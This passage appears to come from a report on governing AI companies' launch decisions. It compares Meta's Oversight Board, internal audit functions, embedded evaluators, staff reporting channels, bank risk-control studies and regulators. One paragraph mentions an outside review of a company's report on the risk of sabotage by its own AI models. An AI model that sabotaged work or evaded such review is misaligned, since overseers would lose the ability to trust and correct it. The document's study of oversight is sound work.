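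Meta's Oversight Board has more financial protection than most committees. According to Schuett and colleagues, it had an annual budget of $20 million in 2023, and Meta funded its trust several years in advance. Meta also appointed the trustees, so the Board was not completely separate from the company. The Board had 22 part-time members, who reportedly earned six-figure salaries. A special committee chose the first members, and the Board has since selected new ones itself. Google handled membership less carefully in 2019, when it appointed an advisory council that included controversial members and shut it down a week after announcing it.

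The Oversight Board's decisions to remove or restore particular posts bind Meta, but Meta only has to respond to the Board's recommendations on wider policy. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), by Board members Yoshino and Lemos, reports more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Board has an interest in that figure, and "in part" could include minor concessions.

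Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that can make binding decisions. They recommend funding that the company cannot take back, fixed terms, removal only for cause, and published reasons. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose governing agreement is not public and whose trustees serve one-year terms.

Critics of the Oversight Board think it has too little power to be a model for anyone. In 2020, academics and campaigners set up a rival body, the Real Facebook Oversight Board, because they considered the official one too limited. Meta still writes the rules for its platforms, and when it loosened those on hateful speech in January 2025, the Oversight Board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting hastily.

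The critics' point matters even more for AI, because restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying Heron costs its company 50 million dollars. Meta's compliance in cheap cases is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would accept an expensive refusal. Still, the Board shows that a company can hand over a defined set of decisions by contract and pay for independent people to make them. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to give an outside board that much power.

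### Internal audit

An internal audit function is a team that checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board of directors. Schuett argues that AI companies need one because part-time directors rely on executives for information, and executives may tell the directors what they want to hear. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company is following its safety framework only superficially. If a questionnaire has replaced human reviewers, auditors could also reassess a sample of the resulting decisions by hand.

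*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a governance audit that would cover a company's safety committees, launch gates and controls on overrides. This is the cheapest kind of audit because it relies mostly on interviews and documents, but a company can have good procedures on paper and fail to follow them. The credit agency Equifax had documented procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known weaknesses unrepaired. Auditors should therefore check whether a release lock blocks an unsigned model, as well as reading the policy.

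Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit might find a skipped review only after three more launches. They suggest extra reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, when something goes wrong, such as a deployment without a required sign-off. Even these would usually come too late to stop a launch. A program that compared the list of releases with the list of approvals every day would find a missing approval much sooner.

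Audits take time from the people who do the safety work, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them, so the board, not the chief executive, should appoint the head of audit and set their pay. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which keeps the most sensitive data inside the company while adding some independence.

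Most companies have not promised even a basic internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for it.

### Embedded evaluators and protected channels for staff

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company for a long time. They can notice practices that employees have come to accept, and their careers depend less on the managers whose launch they examine. But they cost money and create another way for secrets to leak.

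A company can limit what outside evaluators learn by restricting their access. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence directly. That may be a sensible compromise on security, but it would not reliably reveal that someone had overruled a committee. A company could also end the contract of an evaluator it disliked. A fixed term, and a right to tell the board or the public when the company refuses access, would make both harder.

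Employees often know about a problem before any outsider does. Schuett suggests that internal audit could receive their reports, because it is independent of management and can go straight to the board. Reporting internally would also keep dangerous technical details inside the company. But investigating mistaken reports takes time, and a badly run channel can expose the employees who use it.

Managers can evade the protection for staff who raise concerns by citing a different reason for punishing them. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026 disagree about whether this happened. One remedy would be to require approval from the board's safety committee before the company dismisses anyone who recently raised a concern about a launch. Staff should also be able to report a reckless decision that breaks no rule.

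### Evidence from banks

Banks offer the best statistical evidence on whether strong internal controls reduce risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used the banks' annual reports and other filings to build an index of how important risk managers were in each bank and how well its board oversaw risk.

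The researchers measured extreme risk by a bank's average share return on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had less of this risk during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits relative to their assets. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was followed by lower extreme risk in the next, even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks.

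Cautious banks might choose both stronger controls and safer investments. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this, since banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian crisis later had weaker controls than others. Their further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not fully explain the results, but they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

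The results also concern losses to the banks' own shareholders. They suggest that strong risk managers could help an AI company avoid launches that would hurt the company, but they are much weaker evidence about launches that benefit the company at other people's expense. The index does not measure whether risk managers had a veto.

Banks with a higher index had better share returns during the crisis, but not in other years. Investors might therefore give an AI company little credit for paying for a strong committee until an accident happens.

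### The regulator behind the committee

The internal bodies in these examples have different kinds of outside support.

| Setting | Internal or attached body | What it can do | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Risk managers | Varies from bank to bank | Bank supervisors |
| Medical trials | Data monitoring committee | Usually advises | Ethics committees and drug regulators |
| NASA | Technical authority | Sets safety requirements and decides on waivers | The head of NASA, a government agency |
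| Meta | Oversight Board | Makes binding decisions on individual posts | A contract and public pressure |
| AI companies | Safety committee | Usually advises | Mostly the board and public pressure, with limited legal powers |

A drug company that ignores its monitoring committee may later have to justify that decision to the regulator whose approval it needs to sell the drug. An AI company in the United States can generally start selling a model without a regulator's approval. Without such a regulator, an AI safety committee with the same advisory role would have much less influence than a drug monitoring committee.

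A regulator would not fully solve the problem either, because an AI company could set up a powerless safety committee just to satisfy it. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appoint powerless risk managers for the same reason. Their results count against this as a general explanation, but it could still be true of some banks.

Schuett concludes that voluntary internal audit is not enough and that AI companies will eventually need regulation. Until then, a company can give its committee some legal support by writing the approval requirement into the framework it publishes under California law.
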